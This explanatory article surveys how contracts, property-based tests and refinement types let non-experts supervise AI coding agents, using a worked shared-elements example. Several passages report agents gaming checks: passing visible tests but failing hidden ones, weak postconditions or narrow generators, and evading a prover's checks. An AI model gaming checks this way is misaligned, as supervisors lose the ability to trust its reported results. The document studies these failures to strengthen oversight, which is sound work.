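# Which specification formalisms let non-experts supervise coding agents

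## What it means to supervise a coding agent through a specification

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and edits software on a person's behalf. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, not how it does it. If the specification is precise enough, a machine can check a program against it, so people who cannot read everything an agent writes can supervise the agent by deciding what the code must do and leaving the check to the machine. Notations for specifications differ in what they can express, how hard they are to write and read, and how easily an agent can satisfy them without doing what the person wanted.

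### Why review moves away from the code

Coding agents write code faster than people can read it. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the output, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The sample is not representative and the answers are self-reported, but most of the respondents read code as part of their job. A practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an agent's implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it.

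So developers check something smaller than the code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they sometimes took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) write in *SpecBench* that once agents produce more code than anyone can review, oversight "collapses onto a single surface", the automated test suite. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) uses illustrative figures to show the hoped-for saving, with an engineer reading a 25-line formal specification instead of 5,000 lines of agent-written code. This saves work only if the 25 lines are enough to define the behaviour and the engineer can read them.

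Someone who cannot program cannot supervise a coding agent by reading its code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without software training who ran a healthcare platform that coding agents had built for her. She could open a page in a private test copy and judge whether it behaved as she wanted, but she could not see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had finished. Several of her backup monitors checked only that intermediate steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed. This is a single case, but it shows that giving a supervisor less to check helps only if those checks cover what she needs to know.

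Supervising a coding agent through a specification is one case of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined this as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) widened it to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual strategy as turning supervision into an easier task, for instance by having a second model criticise the first or having two models debate in front of a human judge. Specifications follow the same strategy, because a person judges a short statement and a machine checks the long program against it. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues, in a passage it labels opinion, that a reviewer who cannot judge every change can still judge the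 decisions and contracts behind the changes, which are short, stable and far fewer.

Critique and debate require the person to rely on another model's account of the work, whereas a formal checker mechanically checks the long program against the short statement. Supervising through a specification is still a new form of oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

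### The gap between intent and code

If a person asks an agent to "return the elements two lists share", one program might return [2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], while another returns [2,2]. Both answers are defensible. The first program treats the lists as sets and ignores duplicates, while the second counts copies, and each list contains two 2s. The request doesn't specify order either, so for [5,3,2,8] and [3,2], the answer could be [3,2] or [2,3]. Reading either program more carefully would not show which answer the person wants, because neither the code nor the request contains that information.

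Suppose the person wants a sorted result without repeats, here and wherever this example returns. The right answer for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] is then [2]. Stated exactly, a value appears in the result if and only if it appears in both lists, and each entry is larger than the one before it. For any two lists of numbers, exactly one result satisfies both conditions. HumanEval, a widely used set of small Python problems, also includes this task with the same reading.

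Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses almost the same request to illustrate what he calls the intent gap, the difference between what a program does and what its user had in mind. The gap is as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it because it produces more code than people can scrutinise, and because that code is plausible by construction, which makes its errors harder to notice than a human's. A human developer who was unsure about repeats would draw on knowledge of the field or ask, whereas a language model chooses whatever its training data makes likely. Meanwhile, the user has gone from writing the program to supervising it, and sometimes to only using the result.

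Lahiri concludes that the goal should be to translate informal intent automatically into specifications a machine can check, rather than to generate better code, because nothing else scales once people stop reading code. The translation can be partial. It can start with a few tests on inputs where candidate programs disagree, such as the input with repeated 2s, and extend to full logical specifications where failure would have serious consequences. Lahiri also thinks the time is right, because the models that write code can draft specifications too and the checking tools have matured over decades.

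Because an AI model translates the intent into a specification, the specification may also fail to match the intent. Lahiri accepts this and calls validating specifications the central bottleneck. The argument then depends on the empirical assumption that people can spot a wrong specification more easily than a wrong program. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, point out that proposals of this kind have largely taken this for granted.

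Users may not have a complete intent to translate into a specification. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners who write specifications for agents and found that their intent kept developing as they built. This does not make specifications less useful. Some of the practitioners said that reading an agent's draft showed them what they had not yet decided. For example, many people who ask for the shared elements of two lists probably have no view on repeats until they see [2] next to [2,2].

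### Validation and verification

In 1984, the engineer Barry Boehm distinguished validation, which is checking that one is building "the right product", from verification, which is checking that one is building "the product right". *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) quotes this distinction. For a specification, validation means deciding whether it matches what the person wants, and verification means checking that the program meets it.

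*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) writes the verification task as a logical statement, which in words runs:

> For every starting state s and final state t, if φ(s) holds and program P started in s finishes in t, then ψ(s, t) holds.

Here φ is the condition on inputs and ψ is the condition on results. In the running example, φ requires two lists of numbers, and ψ requires the sorted list of their common values, without repeats. The statement covers only runs that finish, and showing that the program always finishes is a separate task. Once someone also defines what each instruction in the language does, every part of the statement is mathematical, so a machine can try to prove it.

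Verification does not involve the user. If we replace ψ with the version that counts copies, the checker works just as well but approves a different program. Machines can therefore take over verification but not validation. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) makes the point that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote under Philipp's supervision. An automatic prover derived 49,280 logical conditions from the programs and proved them all. But in the component for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the procedure for deriving session keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The error surfaced when the first encrypted packet failed against an independent SSH program.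 Philipp could compare the specification with a published standard, but a person who wants the shared elements of two lists can check a specification only against their own intention.

Another AI model can help validate a specification by proposing readings, finding inputs on which they differ and explaining a formula in plain words. But it can only predict which reading the person meant, and the person has to confirm it. Agarwal and colleagues warn against handing the review of a specification to an agent, because that review is the only step at which a human decides how the system should behave. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three.

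### What counts as checkable

A formalism is a notation for specifications together with the method that checks them. Four are candidates for the job:

- Contracts attach conditions to a function or data type: what must hold before a call, after it, and at all times.
- Property-based tests state a general claim about a program and try it on many automatically generated inputs.
- Refinement types narrow an ordinary type by a logical condition, as in "integers that are at least zero".
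- Lightweight formal methods are partial, mostly automatic uses of formal modelling, such as searching a small model of a system for violations.

Most specifications that people now give to agents are prose and belong to none of these. Agarwal and colleagues collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, nearly all of them first committed in 2025 or later. Most of the practitioners they studied found that such files made agents more reliable, though they could not separate this from the models getting better. Lahiri calls prose specifications "informal and uncheckable". To compare prose with code, a checker must interpret both, and an ambiguous requirement fits several programs. For example, "Return the elements two lists share" fits both a program that returns [2] and one that returns [2,2].

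A person can ask an AI model to do the comparison, but the verdict is then also model output. One toolmaker told Agarwal and colleagues that such a command worked about half the time. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) planted 30 faults in four web applications. Their checker, which always gives the same answer for the same code and constraints, found all 30 without a false alarm. The best AI model they asked to look for bugs found 26. The test favored the checker, because every planted fault broke a constraint that the checker's language could express.

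A requirement written in plain English becomes checkable when someone turns it into a test. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a refund that must happen exactly once, however often someone repeats the request with the same key. This translates directly into a test that sends the request twice and looks for a single entry in the ledger. The paper calls a constraint that no tool can enforce "a wish rather than a constraint".

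### Three kinds of supervisor

How much a formalism helps depends on who reads it. A non-programmer, like the woman running the healthcare platform, judges software by using it. She can look at two lists and the answer [2] and say whether that is what she wanted, but she cannot read the loop that produced it. A programmer without training in formal methods can read the loop, and can usually follow a test or a short condition written in Python, but has not learned to read logical notation or interpret a failed proof. Both count as non-experts here. A trained specialist can also read the notation and interpret the failed proof. In Philipp's project, the supervisor wrote no code, contracts or proofs, but had to notice when an agent was evading a check and when the prover's messages had stopped being informative.

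Knowledge of the subject matter is independent of all three. A payroll clerk may know the overtime rules better than a logician, who can understand every symbol of a payroll specification and still miss that the rule is wrong. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that one working group at a September 2025 seminar thought it a bad idea for people without the relevant expertise to build formal models of a domain with AI help, because they cannot properly evaluate the AI's output. The group was happy for domain experts to do it.

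### How to compare formalisms

Expressiveness is the range of requirements a formalism can express. One way to measure it is to collect real failures and count how many the notation could have ruled out. Vir and colleagues had three AI systems build four web applications each, compared the results with expectations they had written beforehand, and found 23 distinct failures. Their notation could express 11 of them. Such a figure applies only to the sample used, and a simple count gives a cosmetic fault the same weight as lost data.

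Researchers measure how hard specifications are to write and read by timing people, scoring their answers and asking how sure they are. In an experiment that Shahar Maoz presented at the seminar, 181 participants worked on logical formulas from a set of 59. Removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. Kaufman and colleagues had 86 Python programmers judge whether a condition correctly described a function, and recorded their confidence along with their accuracy. Confidence matters because a supervisor who is wrong may ask someone if unsure, but will approve the code if sure. Writing and reading need separate measurements because when an agent drafts the specification, the person's remaining work is mostly reading.

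Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for an agent, deliberately or not, to pass the check without doing what the user wanted. Zhao and colleagues measure it as a gap, the agent's pass rate on tests it can see minus its pass rate on tests it never sees. An agent that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. The gap does not distinguish cheating from honest bugs, but this hardly matters to the supervisor, who sees passing tests either way. The measure depends on the hidden tests being fair, and Zhao and colleagues designed theirs to combine only features that the specification already required. Comparing formalisms this way would require keeping the agent, the task and the hidden tests fixed while changing only the visible check.

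A formalism that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another. Vir and colleagues made their language less expressive so that non-programmers could inspect it. A single example, with inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] and output [2], takes almost no effort to read, but a program that always returns [2] would satisfy it.

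## Contracts and property-based tests, which are checked by running the program

The most direct way to check whether a program meets its specification is to run it and test the result against a condition. Contracts and property-based tests both do this, and the conditions can be the same few lines of ordinary code. A contract is checked on whatever inputs the program receives in use, while a property-based test includes a generator that produces inputs.

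### The parts of a contract

A precondition must hold before a call, and a postcondition must hold after it. An invariant is a condition on stored data that must hold whenever no operation is halfway through changing the data. A standard example is the search tree, which stores values at branching points so that each value is larger than everything to its left and smaller than everything to its right. Inserting a value may temporarily disturb that order, but the insertion must restore it before finishing.

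Tony Hoare introduced this way of reasoning about programs in 1969, and its usual notation today is the Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}. It means that if P holds before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards, which is the verification statement from the previous section. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is true, where := gives x a new value, but {x ≥ 0} x := x − 1 {x ≥ 0} is false because x could start at 0. Triples can also be combined. If {P} S {Q} and {Q} T {R} are true, then so is {P} S; T {R}, where S; T means running S and then T. So a supervisor who wants to know whether T can rely on S needs to read Q rather than S.

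A contract also identifies which code is at fault when a check fails, an idea that Bertrand Meyer built into the programming language Eiffel in the 1980s. If a precondition fails, the calling code is at fault, because the contract doesn't require the function to handle such inputs. If the precondition held and the postcondition fails, the function is at fault. If an invariant held before an operation and fails after it, the operation is at fault, provided no other code can change the data directly. Assigning blame matters less when one agent wrote all of the code, but the failed condition still narrows down which part needs repair. These rules assume that the contract is correct, since a wrongly written condition can fail even when the code is correct.

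### A contract for the shared-elements function

In Python, a contract for the running example can look like this, with the agent's program as `agents_code`:

```python
def shared(a, b):
    assert all(isinstance(x, int) for x in a + b)          # precondition
    old_a, old_b = list(a), list(b)                        # copies of the inputs
    result = agents_code(a, b)
    assert all(x in old_a and x in old_b for x in result)  # nothing extra
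    assert all(x in result for x in old_a if x in old_b)   # nothing missing
    assert all(x < y for x, y in zip(result, result[1:]))  # strictly increasing
    return result
```

An `assert` stops the program with an error if the condition after it is false. The precondition requires both lists to contain only whole numbers. The "nothing extra" clause requires every value in the result to occur in both lists. The "nothing missing" clause requires every value in the first list that also occurs in the second to be in the result. Together these two clauses make up the "if and only if" of the definition. The "strictly increasing" clause requires each entry to be smaller than the next, so the result must be in ascending order with no repeats.

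Each clause excludes a different wrong program. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the answer [2,2] has no extra or missing elements, but it is not strictly increasing. A program that always returns [2] passes on that pair of lists but fails on [5,3,2,8] and [3,2], because 3 is missing. Only the "nothing missing" clause catches a program that always returns an empty list, and it is easy to leave out. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for almost the same task. It lacked this clause, but expert reviewers had still labelled it "strong".

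The line that copies the inputs is also easy to leave out. A Python function can change the lists it receives. Without the copies, if the agent's code emptied both lists and returned an empty result, every clause would hold because the contract would be checked against the emptied lists. Eiffel's `old` keyword gives the value an expression had when the call began, but in plain Python whoever writes the contract has to remember to make the copies.

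When all the assertions pass, the supervisor knows that this call finished and its result met the postcondition. Here the postcondition allows exactly one result for each pair of lists, so the answer to this call is right, but a later call could still go wrong. Lahiri notes that run-time checks, unlike testing before release, cover every execution in production, but they slow the program down and detect an error only once something triggers it. For two lists of 10,000 numbers, for example, checking the "nothing missing" clause may take 100 million comparisons, far more than a sensible program needs to compute the answer. Python also skips every `assert` when started with the option `-O`, so a contract that worked during development may do nothing in production. Proving a contract for all inputs in advance avoids these problems but has drawbacks, which the next section describes.

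### How a property-based test runs

A contract checks nothing until someone calls the function. In 2000, Koen Claessen and John Hughes published QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell that makes the calls itself, on random inputs. Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, in *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, describe what such tools have had in common ever since: a program to test, a short property, a generator of inputs and a way of simplifying the inputs that fail. Hypothesis is the standard tool for Python, and a test of the running example in it reuses the clauses of the contract:

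```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_shared(a, b):
    result = agents_code(list(a), list(b))
    assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
    assert all(x in result for x in a if x in b)
    assert all(x < y for x, y in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

The line that starts with `@given` is the generator. It asks for two lists of whole numbers of any length. Suppose the agent's program wrongly counts copies. The test then runs as follows:

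1. The generator produces an input, say [7,3,7,9,1] and [7,0,7,7,4].
2. The tool runs the program on it and gets [7,7].
3. The tool checks the property. If it holds, the tool returns to the first step, and by default it stops after 100 inputs. Here it fails, because [7,7] is not strictly increasing. A crash would also count as a failure.
4. The tool shrinks the failing input. It removes numbers one after another and keeps each removal that leaves the test failing, which gets it to [7,7] and [7,7]. Then it tries smaller numbers and ends at [0,0] and [0,0].

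Hypothesis reruns the smallest failing input before reporting the result, to make sure the failure was not a fluke. The report shows that the program returned [0,0] for the inputs [0,0] and [0,0], and even someone who cannot read the property can judge whether that is correct.

Shrinking often points to the cause as well. In *Property-based testing in Python*, de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026) planted a fault in an addition function so that it subtracted whenever its first number was above 10,000. They tested whether x + y equals y + x, and the tool reduced the failure to 10001 and 1, where 10001 is the smallest first number that triggers the fault. Sometimes the cause is in the specification. In the Hypothesis tutorial, a test of a correct sorting function fails on [1.0, nan, 0] when it is extended from whole numbers to decimals. The value `nan` ("not a number") is neither larger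 nor smaller than anything, so the list has no sorted order, and whoever wrote the test has to add a precondition that excludes `nan`.

Preconditions make inputs harder to generate. To test that inserting a value keeps a search tree valid, the generator has to supply valid search trees. The easy method is to generate arbitrary trees and discard the invalid ones, but for a given shape of tree and n different values, only one of the n! ways of placing the values is valid. That is one in 6 for three values and one in 3.6 million for ten. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method still finds all the bugs in a well-known set of faulty search trees, presumably because small trees are enough to expose them. The method does less well on red-black trees, which have stricter rules, and the paper calls it hopeless for generating C programs whose behaviour is fully defined. The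 alternative is to write a generator that produces only valid inputs, which for complicated data can itself be a research result.

A precondition in the wrong place can also leave a test with nothing to check. Hypothesis's `assume` command discards an unsuitable input and replaces it. A test can instead use `if b == 0: return`, which looks much the same, but Hypothesis then counts each input where `b` is 0 as a pass without checking anything.

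### Kinds of property

The right answer for the shared-elements function is easy to define. For most programs it is harder to define, so testers fall back on a few standard kinds of property. De Oliveira and colleagues sorted a random sample of 367 tests from open-source Python projects into nine kinds. Sorting them took judgement, and the two people who did it agreed only moderately before discussing their differences.

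The most common kind, at 30%, compares the program with another that people already trust, usually because it is simpler or slower. For the running example, the whole test fits on one line, `assert agents_code(a, b) == sorted(set(a) & set(b))`, where `&` takes the values common to two sets. This is equivalent to the three clauses, since both allow exactly one result. It is shorter, but the reader must know how Python handles sets. It also can't detect an error in the expression if the agent's program consists of the same expression.

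Round trips made up 14%. They apply an operation and then its inverse, and check that the result matches the original input, for example by encoding a text and then decoding it. They are easy to write and require no knowledge of the encoded form, but they don't check that form either, so two functions that return their input unchanged also pass.

Other tests compare two runs of the same program. Swapping the two lists should not change which elements they share, so `agents_code(a, b)` should equal `agents_code(b, a)`. A program that counts copies passes this test but fails one that doubles both lists and requires the same answer, because it returns [2] for [2] and [2] but [2,2] for [2,2] and [2,2]. Nobody has to know the right answer for either run, so these tests are useful for programs whose output is hard to predict. In de Oliveira and colleagues' sample, 7% of the tests were in the closest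 category, which checks that different routes lead to the same result.

For programs that store data, the generator can choose the operations as well as the inputs, and the tool checks an invariant after each step. Hypothesis' *Stateful testing* gives the example of a counter that starts at 0 and goes up in twos, with the invariant that it stays even. A planted fault adds an extra 1 once the counter passes 50. The first 25 steps are correct and the 26th takes the counter to 53, so no test of a single step from a fresh start would find the fault. Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* runs the same generated sequence of operations on a real database and on a simple in-memory dictionary, which serves as the trusted program, and looks for any difference.

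In practice, people mostly use a few of these. *Property Based Testing in Rust, How is it Used?* (Derbenwick, 2025) examined 86 tests written in Rust, and more than three quarters were comparisons with a trusted program, round trips or conditions on a system's state. In a collection of 28,928 Python tests that the developers of Hypothesis released in 2026, the average test exercises only around 30 lines of the user's code, though some cover entire programs.

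### How much a passing test establishes

Suppose a share p of the inputs that a generator produces would expose a certain bug. One random input misses the bug with probability 1 − p. If the inputs are independent, the probabilities multiply, so n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n:

| Inputs tried | Bug shows on 10% of inputs | On 1% | On 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
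| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.7% |

With the default of 100 inputs, a bug that shows on 0.1% of inputs escapes about nine times out of ten. A bug that shows on 3% of inputs or more would be caught with a probability of at least 95%, so 100 passes are fairly good evidence against bugs that common. Equally good evidence against bugs that show on 0.1% of inputs takes about 3,000 passes. Developers sometimes run fewer than 100 inputs. Among the tests in de Oliveira and colleagues' sample that set the number by hand, the most common choice was 10.

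The size of p depends on the generator as much as on the bug. The program that wrongly counts copies, for example, shows its mistake only if some value occurs at least twice in both lists. If the generator makes lists of five numbers, each drawn evenly from 0 to 9, this happens for about 6.6% of the pairs of lists. Testing ten inputs would then miss the mistake half the time, and testing 100 would miss it about once in a thousand times. If the generator instead draws from the roughly four billion whole numbers that fit into 32 bits, only about one pair in 170 million has any value in common. Almost every test would then compare lists that share no values, and a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

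Real tools are designed to avoid this, so they do not fit the formula exactly. Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* explains that the tool deliberately draws inputs unevenly. It favours values at the ends of a range, collects constants from the program's source code, and copies parts of earlier inputs to catch bugs that appear only when two values are equal. That should raise p for many bugs, but inputs that reuse earlier ones are not independent, and nobody can work out p in advance. The table is best read as a rough guide to how slowly assurance grows for rare bugs.

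The formula also assumes that the program behaves the same way each time it gets the same input, and that the property fails whenever the program is wrong. If the property does not cover a bug, p is zero for that bug, however many inputs the tool tries. It is also zero if the generator cannot produce the inputs that trigger the bug, as when the program mishandles negative numbers but the generator produces only numbers from 0 to 9. An agent can use narrow generators and weak postconditions to pass a check without doing the work. If a function accepts only the whole numbers from 0 to 19, Hypothesis can try all 20 and stop. The test is then as good as a proof, provided the function depends on nothing else.

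### How many faults human-written properties catch

Nobody knows p for real bugs, but researchers can plant faults and count how many the tests catch. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as > in place of ≥. A test catches a mutant by failing. Keles and colleagues judged generators by mutants rather than by code coverage (the share of the code that the tests run), because higher coverage does not always mean that tests find more bugs.

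In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, the largest study of this kind on property-based tests, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) collected 426 programs that use Hypothesis, automatically sorted the tests into 12 categories, and ran mutation testing on 40 projects. On average, a property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as an ordinary unit test, whose inputs a person chose. Tests that looked for exceptions, checked whether a collection contained something, or checked the type of a result are among the simplest to write, yet they were more than 19 times as effective as the other kinds of property-based test.

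*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) cites further figures from Ravi and Coblenz's study, which show that unit tests caught more mutants in total. Of the 1,610 mutants that the tests detected, unit tests caught 1,365 and property-based tests caught 467, including 245 (15% of those detected) that unit tests missed. Unit tests did better in 32 of the 40 projects and property-based tests in six. Property-based tests can still catch more mutants per test because projects have far more unit tests. For a person supervising an agent, the figure per test is arguably more relevant, because a person has to read each test. That figure somewhat favors property-based tests, since one of them may run 100 inputs and still count as a single test. Developers also choose where to write each kind of test, so the comparison does not show what would happen if both kinds covered the same code.

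Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of inputs. Of the mutants that property-based tests eventually found, 76% were found within the first 20 inputs and, by Canedo's account, 96% within 350. If every mutant had been equally easy to expose, the first figure would mean that each input had about a 7% chance of exposing a given mutant, and 100 inputs would have found nearly all of them. The slower progress suggests that many of the faults were easy to expose and a few were hard. These percentages don't by themselves justify using few inputs, because they leave out the mutants that no input exposed, which are the ones a supervisor should worry about.

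Canedo's own results are less encouraging. They come from an air traffic control simulator, for which AI tools wrote both the code and the property-based tests under Canedo's direction. Across four modules and 366 mutants, the property-based tests caught only 3 mutants that the ordinary tests had missed, though per test they caught 6 to 33 times as many. This was partly because some tests took their expected values from the code they were testing. For example, aircraft in the simulator fly a racetrack-shaped loop while waiting to land. One mutant lowered their speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the turns 24% tighter. The test allowed a deviation of only 6%, but it still passed because it calculated the loop's expected width with the program's own function, at the same wrong speed. When the test used a value from published flight procedures instead, it caught 8 more of that module's 46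 mutants. These results come from one system and one author, so the numbers may not apply to other projects, but the mistake is easy to make, particularly for an agent that can see the code while writing the tests.

### What neither method can check

Some requirements, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", concern runs that never end. No finite run can show that a server broke this rule, because a server that has not answered after an hour may still answer in the next minute. A finite run can show that a server broke the rule "the server never sends the same invoice twice", though not that it will always keep it. People usually make the first kind of requirement checkable by adding a deadline, but "every request gets an answer within five seconds" is a different requirement. Postconditions also fail to catch endless loops, because the function never returns and so the check never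 runs. A test with a time limit would at least detect the loop.

Conditions checked by running a program must also require only a finite number of checks. The clauses for the running example cover every possible value, but checking the values in the lists is enough, because a value in neither list should not be in the result either. Often no such shortcut exists. For example, to confirm that two formulas agree for every whole number, a program would have to try every number. Lahiri points out that specifications for provers often contain conditions of this sort, which a computer cannot simply execute.

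Contracts and property-based tests can also miss errors in programs that do several things at once. If two customers try to buy the last ticket at the same moment, whether the program sells it twice can depend on the order in which its steps run. A generator does not normally choose that order, so a test may pass a thousand times because the order that causes the error never came up. A contract is likewise checked only against the order that occurred.

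Finally, both methods check code by running it, which can cause harm on a live system. A postcondition on a payment can fail after the money has left the account, and a test generator could try 100 random deletions on a real patient database. Testers therefore replace the bank or the database with a stand-in, so the result depends on how closely the stand-in behaves like the real system.

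## Refinement types and lightweight formal methods, which are checked by a solver

Running a program shows what it does only on the inputs someone tried. A checker can cover every input by translating the program and its specification into logical formulas and passing them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To check the claim that every number above 1 is also above 0, the solver searches for a number that is above 1 but not above 0. Any such number is a counterexample, and if the solver establishes that there is none, the claim holds for every number. Refinement types and deductive verification apply this search to the program itself, while lightweight formal methods apply it to a simplified model of the program.

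### Types with conditions

An ordinary type such as `Int` tells the compiler to expect a whole number. A refinement type adds a condition, so `{v : Int | v ≥ 0}` is the type of whole numbers that are at least 0. A programmer can attach refinement types to a function's inputs and result. The input types then correspond to preconditions and the result type to a postcondition (Jhala and Vazou, 2020, *Refinement Types*).

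The type checker accepts a value of one type where the program expects another only if the first type's condition implies the second's. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (Domínguez and Spiwack, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns its input unchanged and whose type requires an input above 1 and a result above 0. The checker accepts this function because any number above 1 is also above 0. If we swap the two conditions, the checker rejects the function, because 1 is above 0 but not above 1.

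Here is the absolute-value function in LiquidHaskell, a tool that adds refinement types to the language Haskell. The refinement type sits in a special comment above the ordinary one:

```haskell
{-@ absolute :: n:Int -> {v:Int | v >= 0} @-}
absolute :: Int -> Int
absolute n = if n > 0 then n else -n
```

The program has two branches, and the checker produces one implication for each:

- In the `then` branch the program returns n, and the checker can assume n > 0. It has to show that n > 0 implies n ≥ 0. A counterexample would have to be both above 0 and below 0, so there is none.
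- In the `else` branch the program returns −n, and the checker can assume that n > 0 is false, so n ≤ 0. It has to show that n ≤ 0 implies −n ≥ 0. A counterexample would need −n below 0, which makes n positive and contradicts n ≤ 0.

Both proofs depend on the branch conditions. Without them, the first claim would be that every whole number is at least 0. If an agent forgot the minus sign in the `else` branch, the second claim would be that n ≤ 0 implies n ≥ 0, and the solver could refute it with n = −1.

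The type is still too weak to define the absolute value, since a function that always returns 0 also satisfies it. Jhala and Vazou's version also requires the result to be at least as large as the input, but a function that returns the absolute value plus 1 satisfies that too. An exact type must require that v ≥ 0 and that v is either n or −n.

The proof also treats an `Int` as a whole number of any size. On a real machine, a Haskell `Int` usually has 64 bits, and negating the smallest one, −9,223,372,036,854,775,808, gives the same negative number because its positive counterpart doesn't fit. So the function that passed the check can return a negative result. Jhala and Vazou say that their system assumes basic operations such as addition behave as their types specify. Stricter types for those operations can rule out overflow, but they leave more to prove.

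### What liquid types give up

If conditions could be arbitrary formulas, no algorithm could decide every implication between them, and the checker would sometimes run forever or stop without an answer. *Liquid Types* (Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala, 2008) introduced liquid types, which restrict the conditions so that checking always ends with an answer.

The first restriction is on the logic. In Jhala and Vazou's account, conditions can use comparisons, addition, "and", "or", "not" and some other theories that solvers can decide, such as sets. They cannot use "for all" or "there exists", or multiply two unknown numbers. As a result, whether a program passes does not depend on a particular solver's shortcuts, and a failed check has fewer possible causes.

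Liquid types also restrict what the tool can work out on its own. Programmers would not want to write a refinement for every intermediate value, so the tool infers most of them from a fixed list of templates. Take a function that returns x if x > y and y otherwise, with the templates `0 ≤ v`, `⋆ ≤ v` and `v < ⋆`, where ⋆ stands for any variable. Filling in x and y gives five candidate conditions on the result:

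| Candidate | When x > y, the result is x | When x ≤ y, the result is y | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ v | can fail | can fail | no |
| x ≤ v | holds | holds | yes |
| y ≤ v | holds | holds | yes |
| v < x | fails | fails | no |
| v < y | fails | fails | no |

*Gradual Liquid Type Inference* (Vazou, Tanter and Van Horn, 2018) describes how the tool starts with all the candidates and removes those that fail until all the rest hold. Here it infers that the result is at least x and at least y. This is true but incomplete, because no template requires the result to be one of the two inputs.

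This can save programmers much of the work of writing annotations. In a set of benchmark programs annotated by hand for an earlier system, annotations made up 31% of the text. Rondon and colleagues proved the same property, that the programs never read outside an array, with annotations making up under 1% of the text. Their system rejects some safe programs, either because the templates don't fit or because its test for whether one type implies another is deliberately conservative. The programmer can then add a template or have the condition checked at run time, as a contract does.

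Inferred types describe what the code does, but a supervisor needs a statement of what it should do, so someone still has to write the types of the main functions. Inference can even produce a type that permits no inputs. Vazou and colleagues give the example of a division function that the program never calls. The tool infers the input condition "false", which no input can meet, and the function passes the check because everything follows from "false".

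A programmer can also make LiquidHaskell accept a type without checking it by writing `assume` in front. Domínguez and Spiwack did this for a function that picks an unused variable name, because LiquidHaskell lacked good built-in support for a library function used there. They justified the assumption informally and recommend doing so systematically, since a false assumption can let a faulty program through. If an agent writes the annotations, the supervisor needs a list of every `assume`, which a text search can provide.

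### The running example as a refinement type

The shared-elements function seems to need a "for all", because its definition covers every value that the two lists might share. Sets avoid this. LiquidHaskell's *Elemental Measures*, a chapter of the tool's tutorial, defines `elts` as the set of values in a list and `unique` as true when no value occurs twice. With these, most of the specification fits in one type:

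```haskell
{-@ shared :: xs:[Int] -> ys:[Int]
           -> {v:[Int] | unique v && elts v = Set_cap (elts xs) (elts ys)} @-}
```

`Set_cap` is the intersection, the set of values that two sets have in common. The equation replaces both the "nothing extra" and the "nothing missing" clauses of the Python contract, because two sets are equal only if neither has a value that the other lacks. The equation ignores copies, because [2] and [2,2] have the same set of elements, so without `unique` the program that counts copies would pass. The type doesn't specify the order either, so [2,3] and [3,2] are both acceptable. LiquidHaskell can also require an order, but that takes another annotation on the list type.

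Suppose the agent's program takes the first value x off the first list and computes the answer for the remaining values. It then puts x in front of that answer if x is in the second list and not yet in the answer. Let X be the set of remaining values in the first list, Y the set of values in the second, and R the set of values in the answer so far. The checker assumes that the inner call satisfied its type, so R = X ∩ Y, where ∩ means intersection and ∪ means union. It then has two cases to prove:

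- If the program adds x, then x is in Y, and the checker has to show that {x} ∪ R = ({x} ∪ X) ∩ Y.
- If the program leaves x out, then x is either missing from Y or already in R, and the checker has to show that R = ({x} ∪ X) ∩ Y.

Both equations follow from the solver's built-in rules for sets. The assumption about the inner call is not circular, because the inner list is shorter each time and the checker handles the empty list directly.

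Someone who reads only the type of `shared` still has to trust the definitions of `elts` and `unique`. If an agent defined `elts` to always return the empty set, both sides of the equation would be the empty set, and any list without repeats would satisfy the type.

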